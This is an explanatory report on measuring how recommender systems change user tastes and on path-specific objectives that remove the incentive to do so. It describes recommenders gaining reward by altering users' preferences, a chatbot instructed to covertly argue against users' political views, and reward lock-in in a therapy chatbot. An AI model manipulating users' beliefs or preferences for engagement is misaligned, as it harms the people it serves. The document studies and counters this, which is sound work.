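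It takes one line to prove what the cookie-cookie-day test measures. The long-term group's average is E[Y(1, P(1), M(1))] and the one-day group's is E[Y(1, P(0), M(0))]. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting E[Y(1, P(0), M(1))], gives

{E[Y(1, P(1), M(1))] − E[Y(1, P(0), M(1))]} + {E[Y(1, P(0), M(1))] − E[Y(1, P(0), M(0))]}.

This is the personalization effect plus the user learning effect. The test still measures the narrow direct effect correctly, as the difference between the one-day group and users who have the old version throughout. A larger sample would not help separate the personalization effect from the user learning effect.

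The test can go badly wrong even when nobody's tastes ever change. In one example, a film service adds a label to award-winning films. Film A has won an award, and when the service recommends it, people watch it 5% of the time without the label and 20% of the time with it. Film B has no award, and people watch it 10% of the time whether or not the service uses the label.

For the long-term group, the recommender learns that film A does better and recommends it, so these users watch 20% of their recommendations. For the one-day group, it has learned from unlabelled films that film B does better, so it recommends film B, and these users watch 10%. The 10-point gap is entirely due to personalization, although it looks like user learning. The narrow direct effect is zero, because users with the old version also get film B and watch it 10% of the time.

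The error can also make a change look harmful. Suppose the label attracted clicks on films that people soon stopped watching. A recommender that learned from clicks would offer more of these films to the long-term group, who would then watch for less time than the one-day group, even though the users themselves hadn't changed.

The order of the split matters here too. Suppose viewing averages 32 minutes under the old version, and the averages under the new version are as follows:

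| | Old tastes | New tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender has learned what it would under the old version | 35 | 37 |
| Recommender has learned what it would under the new version | 38 | 43 |

By the definitions above, the direct effect is 3 minutes, user learning is 2 and personalization is 6. But once the recommender has learned, users' new tastes add 43 − 38 = 5 minutes. The extra 3 minutes are an interaction, because the recommender has learned to serve the new tastes. An auditor who reported only the 2 minutes for user learning would understate how much of the gain depended on changes in users.

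### Switch, Freeze and Clustered designs

Researchers have proposed three extensions of the cookie-cookie-day test that measure user learning in a personalised system.

The *Switch* design adds a third group that has the new version throughout. The company bases each member's recommendations on the history of someone in the one-day group who behaved similarly before the test. In the film example, this group would see labels but get film B, and would watch 10% of the time. Comparing it with the one-day group gives the correct user learning effect of zero, and comparing the long-term group with it gives the personalization effect of 10 points. The matches are imperfect, because another person's history is never exactly what the member's own would have been. If poor matches reduce viewing by 2 minutes, the estimate of user learning will be 2 minutes too low and the estimate of personalization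 2 minutes too high. A larger pool reduces this error by making better matches easier to find.

The *Freeze* design bases the third group's recommendations on what each person did before the test. This is easier to build than Switch, but people's interests change over eight weeks for reasons unrelated to the ranking. The one-day group's recommendations keep up with these changes while the frozen group's do not, so the frozen group may watch less because its recommendations are out of date. Freezing the one-day group's recommendations at the same date would avoid this imbalance.

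The *Clustered* design needs no third group. The company sorts users into fixed clusters before the test and personalizes for each cluster as a whole, so members of the long-term and one-day groups in the same cluster get the same recommendations. Each person still has some influence on her cluster's recommendations, which the company can reduce by using larger clusters or by basing each person's recommendations on everyone else in the cluster. The design assumes that a change in disposition adds the same amount of engagement whatever the recommender has learned, which is false in the table above. It also needs a separate A/B test to measure the total effect or the personalization effect.

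#### What a simulation and Google's adverts show

The researchers compared the designs in a simulated film service with 4,000 users. In each of 50 periods, the service recommended each user one film, either award-winning or standard, based on what that user or cluster had watched before. A label raised the chance of watching an award-winning film by 50 percentage points. Tastes never changed, so the true user learning effect was zero.

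The ordinary cookie-cookie-day test wrongly found positive user learning. Switch, Freeze and Clustered all gave estimates close to zero. So did a version without personalization, but it gave users worse recommendations. Clustered overestimated the direct effect because labels led the treated members of each cluster to watch more award-winning films. The service then recommended more of these films, the ones on which a label makes a difference, to everyone in the cluster.

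The simulation's conditions favored the new designs. Users fell naturally into four clusters, and Switch matches came from within the correct cluster. Interests did not drift, so frozen information never became stale. The main limitation is that a simulation in which users' tastes never change can show that a design avoids false alarms, but not that it would detect a real change.

Studies of a Google advertising recommender show that the effects of personalization can be mistaken for user learning in practice. Researchers measured the difference between long-term and newly exposed users with personalization on, then switched it off briefly and measured again. The two results differed, and the gap was larger in studies where the recommender's information about the two groups differed more. The gap was also in the direction expected from that difference. The published results use a proprietary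 scale, so they don't show how much of the apparent user learning on other platforms might be due to personalization.

Mixing the two effects also makes forecasts unreliable, because the effects develop at different speeds. In another simulation, personalization eventually added 1 unit of engagement and user learning took away 3, but personalization developed three times as fast. After a week, the two effects were about +0.41 and −0.48, so a cookie-cookie-day test would show almost no change, even though the combined effect would eventually reach −2.

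### When recommendations form the tastes

The model behind these designs lets users' tastes depend on which version they have had and for how long, but not on which items the recommender showed them. This assumption may be reasonable for a label on films, since people can learn to trust the label whichever films they see. But it is a poor one for a video feed, where people probably acquire a taste for short clips by watching them.

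Under the model, someone in the Freeze group develops the same tastes as someone in the long-term group. Suppose instead that the new ranking, after eight weeks of learning from clicks, fills the feed with short clips and gives 30% of users a new taste for them. With frozen personalization, the same ranking shows fewer clips, and only 10% of users acquire the taste. If the taste adds 20 minutes of viewing under either feed, changed tastes add an average of 6 minutes per user in the long-term group but only 2 in the Freeze group. The company would then estimate a user learning effect of 2 minutes and attribute the other 4 to personalization, because freezing the feed also changed the tastes users developed.

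Switch has the same problem. In the Clustered design, everyone's tastes develop in response to a feed the platform wouldn't normally show them, and the one-day group may acquire some of the new taste from recommendations based on other members' clicks.

The Google advertising studies offer some evidence against this worry. Researchers tried several personalization settings while users were learning, and got similar estimates of user learning when they later switched personalization off. But the studies measured how readily people click on adverts, which may depend more on the general quality of the adverts than on their subject. A feed that shows someone comedy for eight weeks seems much more likely to change what they enjoy.

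Switching off personalisation only during the measurement seems a better way to study tastes. The company would let the new ranking personalise normally for eight weeks, then briefly show the long-term and one-day groups the same unpersonalised feed. Tastes would develop as they do in ordinary use, and the comparison in the example would give the full 6 minutes. The result would still leave out any extra viewing that occurs only when a personalised feed serves the new taste, and it would include the effects of habits and knowledge of the app as well as tastes.

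Preference change can also raise engagement through personalization. A user who comes to like short clips clicks on more of them, the recommender responds by offering more, and she watches for longer. The three-part split counts these extra minutes as personalization, although they would not exist if her tastes had stayed the same. Early clicks are a recanting witness because they shape both tastes and recommendations, so even these designs cannot fully divide the gain. A large personalization effect therefore does not prove that the company only learned more about its users' existing tastes.

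### Recommenders that learn from everyone

All three designs also assume that the recommendation algorithm does not retrain on data from the experiment. In practice, platforms often update a model shared by all users, so one test group's behaviour can affect what the other sees.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) argues that this usually makes new systems look worse than they are. When only a small share of users has the new version, the shared model learns mostly from users of the old one. New kinds of content may not reach enough viewers to become popular, and creators have little reason to adapt to the new rules. The test therefore measures the new version under conditions the old one created.

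Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before each of two launches, yet engagement rose after both. They also report that changes to the ranking algorithm produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. These cases are suggestive, but the short paper gives no figures and doesn't say how the later analyses ruled out other changes on the platform. Creators had also updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, so some of the later gain came from those updates rather than from changes in users or the recommender.

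One remedy is to make the test groups equal in size and train a separate model for each on that group's data alone. Zheng and Zhao warn that this can take too many resources at scale. A check that needs fewer resources is to increase the new version's share of users in stages, including one where half of them have it, and see whether the estimated effect grows. A growing effect would show that something adapts to wider use, but not whether it is the model, the creators or the users.

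### The sleep-reminder campaign

The Chinese short-video campaign mentioned earlier, in which celebrities told people to go to bed, shows how hard it is to distinguish what a recommender has learned from a change in users. Luo and colleagues studied 200,000 users of a platform that had randomly assigned a tenth of its users to the campaign for about a week in 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of the reminder videos for each user in the campaign group until one appeared in their feed. In that group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

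During the campaign, total use rose by 2.18% and late-night use by 14.75%. The increase in total use fell to around 1% after the campaign and lasted about six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. These are averages over everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never saw a reminder. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, late-night use rose by 93% among the people who saw one because of the boost, which is a large effect for a single video of less than 30 seconds.

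Luo and colleagues' explanation, which they call *forced exploration*, is that the campaign revealed an existing demand for celebrity content. Ordinary recommendations had included too little of this content for the recommender to learn who liked it.

Several findings support this account. The mix of recommendations changed across 38 categories of content and stayed changed for weeks after the boost ended. The categories that gained the most had often appeared alongside celebrity content in fans' feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. That counts against the idea that the campaign simply made people like the platform more.

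The main alternative explanation is that the reminders advertised celebrities and similar entertainment. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the platform recommended from the proportion of those recommendations that people watched. They expected advertising to raise this proportion most for content related to celebrities. The proportion rose in almost every category, but the increase was not significantly related to how closely the category was linked to celebrities (p = 0.23). They conclude that the recommender probably got better at choosing videos within each category, though they do not rule out advertising.

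This test can miss preference change, because a recommender responds to new tastes as well as to existing tastes it has just discovered. Suppose the platform used to recommend ten celebrity videos a day to someone, who watched four. The campaign makes her keener on celebrities, and she starts watching more of the videos. The recommender then offers 20, including some that interest her less, and she watches eight. She watches 40% both before and after, so a change in the feed with no change in the proportion watched doesn't rule out preference change.

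Other results fit the forced-exploration account only loosely. During the campaign, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9%, but the share for celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5%. As Luo and colleagues expected, celebrity recommendations increased most among users who had previously received a moderate amount, but the estimated differences between groups are not statistically significant.

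Habit is another possible explanation. Late-night use stayed elevated longer than total use did, as one would expect if some people got used to staying up with the app. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because habit would make people repeat old viewing patterns, not reshape their feeds. But a person can get into the habit of watching at 2 a.m. while the recommender separately learns which videos she likes at that hour.

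The experiment gives good evidence that the recommender changed, but it can't show how much of the extra viewing depended on that change. A Switch group could have helped, in which the platform showed some users the reminders but kept recommending what similar users without reminders received. Any lasting increase in that group's viewing would have suggested that the users had changed. The shared model could also pass some of what it learned to the comparison group, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds.

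### User learning estimated from ordinary A/B tests

Cookie-cookie-day tests require a large pool of users and changes to a company's testing software. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, developed a method at Microsoft that needs only an ordinary A/B test. It measures how the gap between the groups changes over time:

User learning by period t = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁),

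where T and C are average engagement in the treatment and control groups. If users of the new ranking watch 5 minutes more than the others in the first week and 11 minutes more in the eighth, the estimate is 6 minutes.

Sadeghi and colleagues' method is more precise than the experimental approach because it compares the same people at different times and divides them into only two groups. If a test has k − 1 periods, the experimental approach divides n users into k groups, and its estimate has a variance of 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance between users. The variance of Sadeghi and colleagues' estimate is 8(1 − c)σ²/n, where c is the correlation between a user's engagement in one period and another. For a test with 14 daily periods and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 30σ²/n for the experimental approach and 4σ²/n for Sadeghi and colleagues' method.

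This method makes a stronger assumption, that any change in the gap comes from users, so it fails if the new version works better at weekends or during holidays. Sadeghi and colleagues think that large errors of this kind are rare. Hohnhold and colleagues had found such variation serious enough to justify a more complicated experiment, which avoids the problem by comparing both groups on the same day. The disagreement may reflect their products, since the small changes in attention to adverts that Hohnhold and colleagues measured are easily lost among seasonal changes. Neither method separates user learning from personalization, and Sadeghi and colleagues' model does not include personalization.

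"User learning" is broad enough to include cases where users' tastes probably didn't change, as in one example from Sadeghi and colleagues. A test on Microsoft's news homepage replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the one next to it by 27%. The increase in clicks on the Mail button then shrank rapidly day by day. Microsoft stopped the test early. Sadeghi and colleagues think people had clicked in confusion, expecting their usual email page, until they learned what the new button did.

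*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that relies on people joining a test on different days. It compares users who have had several days of exposure with newcomers present at the same time, then averages all these comparisons, giving more weight to the precise ones. In simulations based on the clicks of 41,768 users, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those of the cookie-cookie-day method and about a third as wide as those of Sadeghi and colleagues' method. It still treats the whole difference between experienced and new users as user learning, so on a personalised service its estimate is more precise but still mixes changes in users with changes in the recommender.

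Simionato and colleagues also show why the company must keep track of people who leave. They simulated extra adverts that attracted clicks at first but drove users away. Among those who stayed, the long-run effect on clicks was close to zero, but the total value of all users fell. Departures can be mistaken for preference change. If people who dislike short clips leave during an eight-week test, those who remain will like short clips more than newcomers do, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

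### What months of data add

Longer experiments give a better estimate of the total effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants rarely saw an effect change direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But the size of an effect can change a lot. In an experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music streaming service, effects could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

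The effect of a ranking change on engagement sometimes reverses over time, particularly when a platform changes how much its ranking depends on content quality. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of the comparison group by three months.

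These users may have gradually lost patience with clickbait or acquired a taste for better videos, or their tastes may have stayed the same while they learned what to expect from the service. The recommender was also learning from their clicks throughout, and the published accounts mention no group whose recommendations stayed fixed.

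## Experiments that change user dispositions directly

Explaining an A/B test by users' tastes brings non-randomised data into the experiment, as Acharya, Blackwell and Sen warn in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* (2018). The obvious remedy is to randomise dispositions as well. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, studied four ways of doing this. In terms of the video app, they are:

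| Design | What the company randomises | What the data identify | What the company must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The ranking for everyone, and also the taste for some users | The indirect effect if ranking and taste do not interact, otherwise a range | Assigning a taste affects viewing only through the taste |
| Parallel encouragement | The ranking, and for some users a nudge towards or away from the taste | A range for the indirect effect, including one for people who respond to the nudge | The nudge works only through the taste and moves nobody the wrong way |
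| Crossover | Which ranking comes first (in the second period, users get the other ranking but keep their first-period taste) | The indirect effect | Nothing but the taste carries over, and keeping it fixed has no other effect |
| Crossover encouragement | Which ranking comes first, and a nudge to keep the first-period taste | The indirect effect among people who keep it only if nudged | As for crossover, and nobody does the opposite of what the nudge intends |

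### Randomising both the ranking and the taste

In the parallel design, the company splits its users at random into two experiments. The first is the usual A/B test. In the second, the company assigns each user both a ranking and a taste, then measures viewing. Nobody knows how to assign a taste. Even a company that could would need cross-world independence, or some other untestable assumption, to calculate the natural indirect effect.

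Imai and colleagues give an example of how misleading the averages from the two experiments can be. In a version for the app, the outcome is whether a user returns the next day, and there are two equally common types of user:

| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Strong taste under the old ranking | no | yes |
| Strong taste under the new ranking | yes | no |
| Returns under the old ranking | only without the taste | only with the taste |
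| Returns under the new ranking | only with the taste | only without the taste |

In the first experiment, everyone returns under both rankings, and half of users have the taste under each ranking. In the second, half of users return whatever ranking and taste the company assigns. On average, neither the ranking nor the taste seems to affect whether users return. But if users had the new ranking with the tastes they would have under the old ranking, nobody would return. The natural indirect effect is therefore +100 percentage points, and the natural direct effect is −100 percentage points.

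The parallel design identifies the indirect effect if ranking and taste do not interact for any individual. The company can then measure the direct effect in the second experiment and subtract it from the total effect. In the example, ranking and taste interact for every individual, but the interactions average to zero, and the subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero.

The company can at least check whether the new ranking's average effect differs between users with and without the taste. In the short-clips example, the second experiment would show the ranking adding 3 minutes for users without the taste and 13 for users with it. If an analyst ignored this difference, the estimated indirect effect would depend on what share of users the company had given the taste. The estimate would be 11 − 8 = 3 minutes if half of them had it, and 11 − 12 = −1 if nine-tenths did.

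### How wide the remaining range is

Without the no-interaction assumption, the company can only report a range for the indirect effect, which in the example with two types of user is 0 to 100 points. The two experiments together show that everyone returns under the new ranking with the taste it gives them, and that nobody would return with the opposite taste. But they don't show whether the old ranking gives the taste to the same half of users as the new one, which would make the indirect effect zero, or to the other half, which would make it 100 points.

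An ordinary A/B test is less informative. When the mediator and outcome are both binary, the range of indirect effects consistent with its data always includes zero, so without further assumptions the test can't even show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

Imai and colleagues compared the designs in a simulated population based on an experiment about immigration. In the original experiment, a negative news story about a Latino immigrant increased anxiety and opposition to immigration. Among simulated people shown that story, the true indirect effect through anxiety was 30.1 percentage points.

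| Design | Range for the indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary experiment | −17.5 to 82.5 |
| Parallel | 9.0 to 69.3 |
| Parallel encouragement | 2.6 to 71.8 |

Assigning the mediator showed that the effect was positive, but the range was still 60 points wide. The parallel design did not even determine the sign of the pure indirect effect, which was close to zero. These ranges leave out sampling error, so a larger experiment would not narrow them. An auditor trying to tell whether changed tastes caused a quarter or a half of a gain would probably learn little from such a design without further assumptions.

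### Nudges and crossovers

Nudging a disposition is more realistic than assigning one. For example, researchers can try to raise anxiety by asking a random group to write about an event that made them anxious. The task must affect opinions about immigration only through anxiety, an assumption that fails if participants take the task as a hint about the study's purpose. The task must also not make anyone less anxious, but writing about an emotion sometimes calms people down.

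A video company could send some users a weekly email of good short clips in the hope that they acquire a taste for them. But users would also learn the names of comedians from the email and be reminded that the app exists. Both could increase viewing without any change in taste, so the email would probably fail the first condition.

The crossover design needs no assumption about interactions, because it measures each person's viewing under both rankings. A user who starts with the old ranking still has her old taste when she switches to the new one, so her viewing in the second period is Y(1, M(0)). In the short-clips example, comparing these users with those who started with the new ranking would give the correct indirect effect of 6 minutes.

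Imai and colleagues suggest applying the idea to discrimination in hiring. Researchers would take real CVs from Black job applicants and send some to employers unchanged and others with a white-sounding name. The CVs keep each applicant's actual qualifications, so the difference in callbacks is the direct effect of race. Sending the two versions to different employers prevents the first from influencing the response to the second.

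A user's taste may start to shift as soon as the ranking changes, whereas a CV stays the same when someone changes the name at the top. The test described earlier that switches the ranking in the ninth week is a crossover, and several objections to it are doubts about the assumption that effects from the first period don't carry over into the second. If that assumption fails, the second period adds no information and the range is as wide as for an ordinary A/B test.

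The crossover encouragement design works less well for tastes. It assumes that people who get no nudge in the second period have the disposition they would have had if they had seen their second ranking from the start. That is plausible for a passing expectation about public services, one of the mediators Imai and colleagues discuss. But someone who has acquired a taste for short clips over eight weeks will not lose it on the day the ranking changes.

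### Paying people to use their phones less

Habits may be easier to manipulate than tastes, since researchers can pay people to interrupt their habits. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts and analysed data from 1,933 of them. An app recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

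The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants, a 39% reduction. The group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

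Allcott and colleagues interpret the lasting reduction as habit. In their model, a person has a stock of habit, H, built up by past use, x:

Hₜ₊₁ = ρ(Hₜ + xₜ).

Here ρ is the share of the stock that survives from one three-week period to the next, and each unit of the stock adds λ units of use. The model accounts for the two lasting effects as follows:

- First period after payments: 19 = λρ × 56
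- Second period after payments: 12 = λρ × 19 + λρ² × 56

The first equation gives λρ ≈ 0.34. Substituting this into the second gives ρ ≈ 0.3, so without new use, less than a third of the habit remains after each period.

A separate random assignment measured self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Some participants could set daily time limits for their own apps, and this reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The model treats this reduction as the immediate effect of removing self-control problems. Less use then weakens the habit, which reduces use again. In the long run, these rounds multiply the initial reduction by

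1/(1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 2.

The model therefore attributes 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems, and about half of that to habit amplifying them.

The direct measurements are more convincing than the model's 31% estimate. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the time limits would have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and limits. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment ran early in the coronavirus pandemic.

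#### How far a payment isolates habit

The payment is close to a clean nudge. Nobody was paid to use the apps less in the later weeks, so the incentive itself cannot explain the 19-minute reduction. While the payments lasted, participants also reported using the same services slightly less on other devices, so they did not simply move to a computer.

But three weeks of lower use can change more than habit. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned something about life with less screen time and later forgotten it, or let online friendships lapse. The services' recommenders also had less recent behaviour to learn from, which could have made the feed worse and kept use down without any change in the person. Freezing the recommenders' data on each person would have helped to test this.

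The experiment also did not measure habit separately from use. The habit stock H is a sum of past engagement, so using it as the mediator would be circular in the same way as inferring tastes from clicks.

Finally, the experiment did not randomise any feature of the apps, so it provides evidence about how disposition affects engagement but not about how much habit a particular ranking creates. The 31% is therefore not the share of use that platforms caused by design. The role of design has since reached the courts, and a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms (Brookings, 2026). To estimate how much of a new ranking's gain came through habit, a company would have to randomise the ranking and the payments in the same experiment and measure habit some other way, perhaps by how often people open the app without a notification.

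### How much systems change dispositions

Other experiments randomise the system and measure users' dispositions. They test the first link in the preference path, the system's effect on dispositions, and their results vary widely.

#### The feed on X

In the experiment on X's feed described earlier, switching the algorithm on changed specific opinions more than general loyalties. Users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. There was no detectable change in their party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

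Gauthier and colleagues tested whether newly followed accounts could explain this asymmetry. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded both their chronological and algorithmic feeds, including the one they were not using. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. Since a chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, the increase must have come from whom they followed. Switching the algorithm off produced no comparable change. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

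This is good evidence that the algorithm's influence continues after it is switched off, but part of that influence is stored in the user's list of followed accounts. Someone whose opinions had not changed would still see posts from the newly followed accounts. Like the comedy accounts in the earlier example, these accounts are a recanting witness. They would also violate the no-carry-over assumption if X ran a crossover experiment. Because the researchers did not randomise whom people followed, the experiment does not show how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts.

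#### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot that tried to change opinions covertly had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group got a version instructed to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally.

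Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just reached zero. For a monthly payment of $1,500, this equaled a change in support of about 1 percentage point. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues therefore treated the instruction as a nudge. It raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by 0.51 to get the effect on people who had such a conversation because of the instruction:

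0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. That is more believable here than for most nudges, because the instruction applied only when a relevant topic came up. The result is still about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. The persuasive passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

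The trial provides little evidence about the preference path, because changing people's opinions about basic income gives them no obvious reason to use a chatbot more. If anything, the persuasion put people off, as they rated the chatbot as more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. A system trained to maximise engagement would have more incentive to change how much people want to come back.

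#### Liking and wanting a companion

The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues measured that kind of disposition. After every session, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. The researchers used the ratings to track "liking" and the sadness to track "wanting". The two usually moved together, but 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, they estimated one additional person for every 11.

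Measuring the two separately matters for a mediation analysis because they could affect return visits in opposite directions.

The evidence from behaviour is weaker than that from ratings. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate did not differ detectably between warm and cold versions overall, partly because the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects on goodbyes and the wish for companionship, so a company that compared only the warmest and coldest versions could underestimate how much a chatbot can change its users.

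### Why the two links cannot simply be multiplied

Imai and colleagues explain that when effects vary between people, the indirect effect can't be found by multiplying the results of two experiments, one on how a system changes dispositions and another on how dispositions change engagement. Both average effects can be positive while the average indirect effect is negative. For example, multiplying the 6-point rise in the wish for AI companionship from the chatbot trial by another study's estimate of the extra visits each point produces could give an indirect effect with the wrong sign.

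Suppose half of the video app's users are light users, and the new ranking gives many of them a taste for short clips. A few clips now satisfy them in place of one long video, so the taste reduces their viewing by 5 minutes. The other half are heavy users, and the ranking does not affect their tastes. If a heavy user acquired the taste, she would watch 45 minutes more.

| | Light users (50%) | Heavy users (50%) | Average |
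|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share with the taste | 60 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Minutes the taste adds under the new ranking | −5 | 45 | 20 |
| Indirect effect (minutes) | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

One experiment would correctly find that the ranking raises the share of users with the taste by 30 percentage points, and another that the taste adds 20 minutes of viewing. Multiplying these effects gives 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, as in the original short-clips example, but changed tastes actually reduce viewing by 1.5 minutes.

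The error is the covariance, across people, between how much the ranking changes someone's taste and how much the taste changes their viewing:

Indirect effect = (average first link × average second link) + covariance.

In the example, the covariance is −7.5 minutes. It can also be positive, and then the product is too small. Running both experiments on the same users, as in the parallel design, would not reveal the covariance, because each experiment still gives only averages.

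If the company knew who the light and heavy users were, it could multiply the two links within each group and average the results to get the correct −1.5 minutes. This works only if the two links are unrelated within each group. That is harder to believe when the links come from separate studies, because the people who volunteer for a month of conversations with a chatbot may differ from those in the second study, and a wish for companionship that grew out of those conversations may not bring people back as often as one that comes from loneliness.

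## Training a system to ignore gains made through preference change

A company that could estimate the direct part of an engagement gain could also train its recommender on that part alone. Farquhar and colleagues propose doing this with a *path-specific objective*, which rewards a system only for the effects its actions have along certain causal paths. On the video app, the system would earn reward for minutes that come from better matches, but not for minutes that depend on having changed people's tastes.

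Suppose the company is choosing between the new ranking from the short-clips example and a "matching" ranking that leaves tastes as they would be under the old ranking.

| | Minutes without the strong taste | Minutes with it | Share who acquire it | Actual average | Average with the old ranking's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ranking | 33 | 53 | 50% | 43 | 37 |
| Matching ranking | 35 | 50 | 20% | 38 | 38 |

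Ordinary training would choose the new ranking, because 43 minutes is more than 38. A path-specific objective uses the last column and would choose the matching ranking. Subtracting the old ranking's 32 minutes from that column gives natural direct effects of 5 minutes for the new ranking and 6 for the matching one. The objective is therefore the natural direct effect plus a constant 32 minutes, so both measures favor the same ranking.

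Farquhar and colleagues call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it, and they call the rest *robust*. Political views are delicate, for example, since designers may have no way to rank them or may think it unethical to try. In their recommender, users' preferences are delicate but users' loyalty to the service is robust, because they see nothing wrong with earning it through good service.

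### When a system has an incentive to change its users

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal test for whether a system can gain by influencing something. Take the policy that earns the most reward, U. Then imagine that one variable, X, has the value it would have had if the system had taken some other action, a, while everything else stays as the best policy makes it. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every best policy, this changes the expected reward:

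E[U with X as under a] ≠ E[U].

Both averages are conditional on what the system knows when it acts. If the app rewards actual viewing, the best policy in the table produces 43 minutes. The same policy would produce 37 minutes with the tastes that the old ranking would have produced. This 6-minute difference is the natural indirect effect, and it gives the system an incentive to control tastes. The path-specific objective calculates the score using the tastes from the old ranking, whatever the system does, so changing a user's tastes doesn't raise the score.

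For a single decision, a causal graph can rule this incentive out. The incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies this rule to media recommenders and explains that such a path shows only that a system may have a goal of influencing users. The system has that goal only if the influence would also increase its expected reward.

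According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a system has an incentive to change users' opinions only if its content influences those opinions and the changed opinions influence the clicks that earn reward. A company can't stop content from influencing people, but it can change what earns reward. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. The system would still try to show people what they like, but it would gain nothing by changing their preferences.

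Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to systems that make many decisions:

1. Choose a default action, such as what the old ranking would show, and assume a policy for later decisions.
2. Estimate the preferences the user would go on to have after the default action.
3. For each action the system might take, simulate the clicks and everything else that would follow, but use the preferences from step 2.
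4. Reward the action according to the engagement in this simulation.

The simulation removes every way the action can affect later preferences, including through clicks. All of these effects remain possible in the real world.

### Choosing the baseline

The score depends on what the designers assume about preferences after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options:

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | What the designers need |
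|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those the user would develop under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how preferences usually change |
| Fixed | The user's preferences at the start | Preferences that would change little anyway |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as approximations. The fixed baseline is the easiest to use, but it ignores ordinary changes in preference. A system trained for years on a teenager's starting tastes would earn reward for showing her cartoons long after she had outgrown them.

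Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious case, in which designers train a therapy chatbot on what a user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this *reward lock-in*.

Any baseline the designers choose must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is considering. If the company estimated "default" tastes from users' latest clicks, the system could raise its score by influencing those clicks, and the incentive to change users' preferences would return.

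The designers also have to decide when the baseline starts. Farquhar and colleagues' general formulas start from the user's current preferences at each decision. This lets the system adapt when someone's tastes change for reasons unrelated to it, but the baseline then also includes any change the system has already caused. If a ranking shifts tastes slightly each week as a side effect, each week's baseline includes all the earlier shifts. Starting from the user's first day avoids this but requires a forecast over a much longer period.

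### The barging example

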